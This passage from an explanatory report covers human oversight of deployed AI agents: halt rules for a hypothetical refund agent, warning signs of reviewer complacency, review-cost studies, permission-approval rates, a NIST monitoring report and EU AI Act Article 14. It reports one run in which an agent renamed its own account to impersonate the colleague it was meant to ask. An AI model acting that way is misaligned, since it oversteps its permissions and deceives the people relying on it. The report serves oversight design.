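| Narrower scope: the agent drafts refunds and staff pay them | 20 or more failures in the sample, or the same serious fault three times in a week | The evaluator or the head of customer service |
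| Halt: the agent loses access to the payment tool | Payments to the wrong people, altered logs, or a record check that has been down for a day | Any reviewer on duty, without asking first |

The first two thresholds allow for chance variation. The shop's limit is 3%, or 12 failures in 400 cases. An agent that fails in 3% of cases would produce 13 or more failures in about four months out of ten, so that result justifies more reading but not a drastic response. It would produce 20 or more in only about one month out of fifty, while an agent that fails in 6% of cases would do so in about four months out of five.

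Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. If a reviewer halts it for a day by mistake, staff have to handle about 480 requests, which is 48 hours of work at six minutes each. That is expensive but limited, whereas payments to a thief may continue until someone acts. Only the operations director should be able to restart the agent, after the evaluator has documented the cause and the repair.

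A reviewer without this authority can see a failure and be unable to stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external group advising the regulator had no power to change how it applied the algorithm.

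Software has to enforce a halt. For example, withdrawing the agent's payment credentials is more reliable than instructing it to stop. Software can also limit what an agent does without halting it. In one business that Pan and colleagues describe, agents that investigate faults can write reports for engineers but can't change the live system.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have left the account renamed. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. After a halt, the shop therefore has to list every payment and message since the fault began and correct them one by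 one.

### Warning signs in the reviewers' figures

Reviewers can become less careful while the agent stays the same. The shop can watch for this by comparing four figures each month (all invented):

| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases approved | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Customers who wrote again about the same refund, per 1,000 cases | 21 | 26 | 34 |
| Median time per review | 5 min 40 s | 4 min 10 s | 2 min 30 s |
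| Seeded failures caught | 27 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

Each trend has an innocent explanation. Approvals rise when the agent improves or when more of the flagged cases are harmless. Customers write more often when the bank is slow. Reviews get shorter when the screen improves. Review time is also a weak signal, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* didn't always do better on the tasks that took them longer. The fall from 27 seeded failures to 22 could easily be due to chance.

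The combination is much harder to dismiss. If the agent had improved, fewer customers should be writing again, and reviewers should still catch the seeded failures. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for a fall from 27 to 14. By May, the evaluator should check the reviewers' workload and the review screen before anyone praises the approval rate.

Bank disputes and other reversals arrive late, so the shop should assign each one to the month in which the agent handled the case. Otherwise, a bad April will look like a bad June, and April's approvals will look justified for two months. Because more disputes may still arrive, the evaluator should compare each month with earlier months as they stood after the same length of time.

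### How much checking people do

People still do much of the checking of deployed agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and reported that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". The data support a weaker claim, because respondents could choose several methods and the question didn't establish which mattered most. The survey covered 86 systems in production or pilot use, but respondents answered this question for only 31. Of those, 23 used human evaluation, 16 used an AI judge and 13 used fixed rules.

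With only 31 answers, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even for a random sample, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers recruited through their professional networks and events for people who build agents. According to their interviews, people remain involved because few tasks have a quick automatic test like those available for code. For example, agents that help obtain insurance approval may get no feedback until a payment is lost or a patient's approval comes late.

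*READY or Not* estimates how much human review a business would need, and shows that an agent's accuracy isn't enough to predict it. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and the researchers accepted answers above a confidence cutoff and sent the rest to a person. They chose each system's cutoff using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, with a target of 76% correct answers overall.

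Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases accepted without review | About 78% | About 84% |
| Accuracy of the system and reviewers together | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Reviewer success rate needed to qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

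The third row comes from working backwards through the equation that the researchers used:

overall accuracy = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Sonnet 5 more reliably gave low confidence to its wrong answers, so its cutoff sent more of the errors to a person. At six minutes a review, the difference between reviewing 39.2% and 29.6% of the shop's 10,000 cases would be 96 hours a month, more than half the total hours in the plan above.

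However, no reviewers took part. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of the cases sent to them right, including those the AI had already answered correctly. If the true figure were 75%, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 wouldn't. The researchers stated the lowest success rate that would be enough, so a business can test whether its own staff reach it.

The size of the gap between the two systems also depends on where their cutoffs fell, and both overshot the 76% accuracy target by several points. Many systems use only a few confidence levels, so a small change in the cutoff can move a large group of cases into review. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable cutoff put its accuracy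 far above the target.

A cutoff like this relies on the system to flag its own doubtful cases, so nobody would see the confident errors, which made up about one in six of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5. A business using this method would still need to check a random sample of the confident answers.

### How often people approve permission requests

Many agents also ask for permission before they act. For example, a coding agent might ask its user before deleting a file. This lets the user prevent harm instead of finding it later, but the requests soon become routine.

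Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That could reflect automation bias, or it could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the requests users should have refused.

Many users stop answering approval requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a reasonable use of their attention. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and they come from the company that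 sells the agent.

The refund shop should have the agent request permission only for actions that are costly and hard to reverse. If staff had to approve every order lookup, they would be approving requests all day and probably treat a £900 payment like another lookup. With only 300 large claims a month, staff have time to judge each one before seeing the agent's proposed payment.

### What NIST found missing

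The shop has to design much of this itself because there is no agreed standard to copy. Rao, Keller and colleagues collected the unsolved problems for NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers.

One barrier they describe is missing ground truth. The correct answers needed to score a system in live use often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. The refund shop's ledger is an exception.

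They also found too little research on feedback loops between people and AI systems, which one attendee called something "we're not thinking about enough". In the refund shop, customers who discover that the agent rarely asks for photos may stop sending them, and dishonest customers may send more claims. The agent would then face harder cases than those the shop tested it on. Reviewers also change as they come to trust the agent or learn which flags they can ignore.

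The report leaves open how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. Attendees worried that human review would become too expensive and too slow as systems spread, but they also doubted automated methods. They asked how often to monitor, and who could act on a problem once someone had found it. The shop's plan answers these questions for one business with good records, but it isn't a general solution.

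The report is better evidence of what practitioners found difficult than of how common each difficulty is. The organisers worked from notes, and the literature review covered papers only up to June 2025. Rao and colleagues give no instructions for monitoring, though they record repeated calls for them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

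Article 14 also names automation bias. A system's design must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article puts the duty on the individual reviewer.

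An amendment in 2026 delayed these rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, exam grading and credit decisions. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

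An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because refunds aren't on the Act's list. A lender that used a similar agent to decide who gets a loan would have to comply.

Given the experiments, awareness is a modest requirement. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed many of its wrong directives. A provider that only adds an on-screen warning may therefore make overseers aware of the bias but not much better at resisting it. Article 14's broader requirement of effective oversight could support a stricter reading, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't require anyone to measure that rate.

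For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, the EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This resembles double review, but the Act doesn't require them to judge before they see the system's match, so their mistakes may be related.

### The Supervisor's advice

The EDPS paper explains why common assumptions about oversight often fail, but it doesn't offer a legal interpretation. For example, many systems can't recognise an unusual case or have no means of passing it to a person, though people commonly assume they will hand over control. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to flag everything that needs a human.

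Another assumption is that a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice. The paper's example is a tool that police in Durham used from 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS recommends treating a system as if it operated alone when people rely heavily on its advice. The refund shop can apply this by counting a case as unreviewed if the reviewer recorded no evidence beyond the agent's message.

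The paper's support for confidence scores is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In Google DeepMind's experiment, showing people a verdict with a confidence score made them less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Scores may still help a business decide which cases to send to reviewers, as they did in *READY or Not*, even if the reviewers don't see them.

### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that rules like these can make people responsible for failures they had little chance of preventing. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and the company behind it.

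In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms seem safe enough to use. On this view, a reviewer who misses most failures could be worse than no reviewer, because the organisation might not have deployed the system without the apparent safeguard.

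The refund shop could easily create this situation. It might give one person 400 cases a day, show the agent's answer first, and require a form for every rejection. If a customer then lost £900, the log would record the reviewer's approval of the payment, but not the manager who set the quota or the supplier that designed the screen.

Defenders of the Act can reply that its duties fall on companies, which must provide usable tools, training and the authority to intervene. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy, so it doesn't treat the overseer as the only safeguard. Imperfect oversight can still prevent harm. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects, but they fixed some that would otherwise have remained.

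This answers the claim that the law itself blames the reviewer, but a company can still blame its staff in practice. It does not answer Green's main objection, because a company can provide the tools and training without finding out whether its reviewers catch failures. Green proposed that government agencies show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on that oversight. Article 14 does not require such evidence, but a business can still set a minimum acceptable catch rate and measure its reviewers against it.

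If its reviewers fall short, the shop should reduce their caseload, change the screen or narrow the agent's work. Its incident reports should also record how many cases the reviewer had that day, what the screen showed, and who set that caseload and chose what the screen showed.
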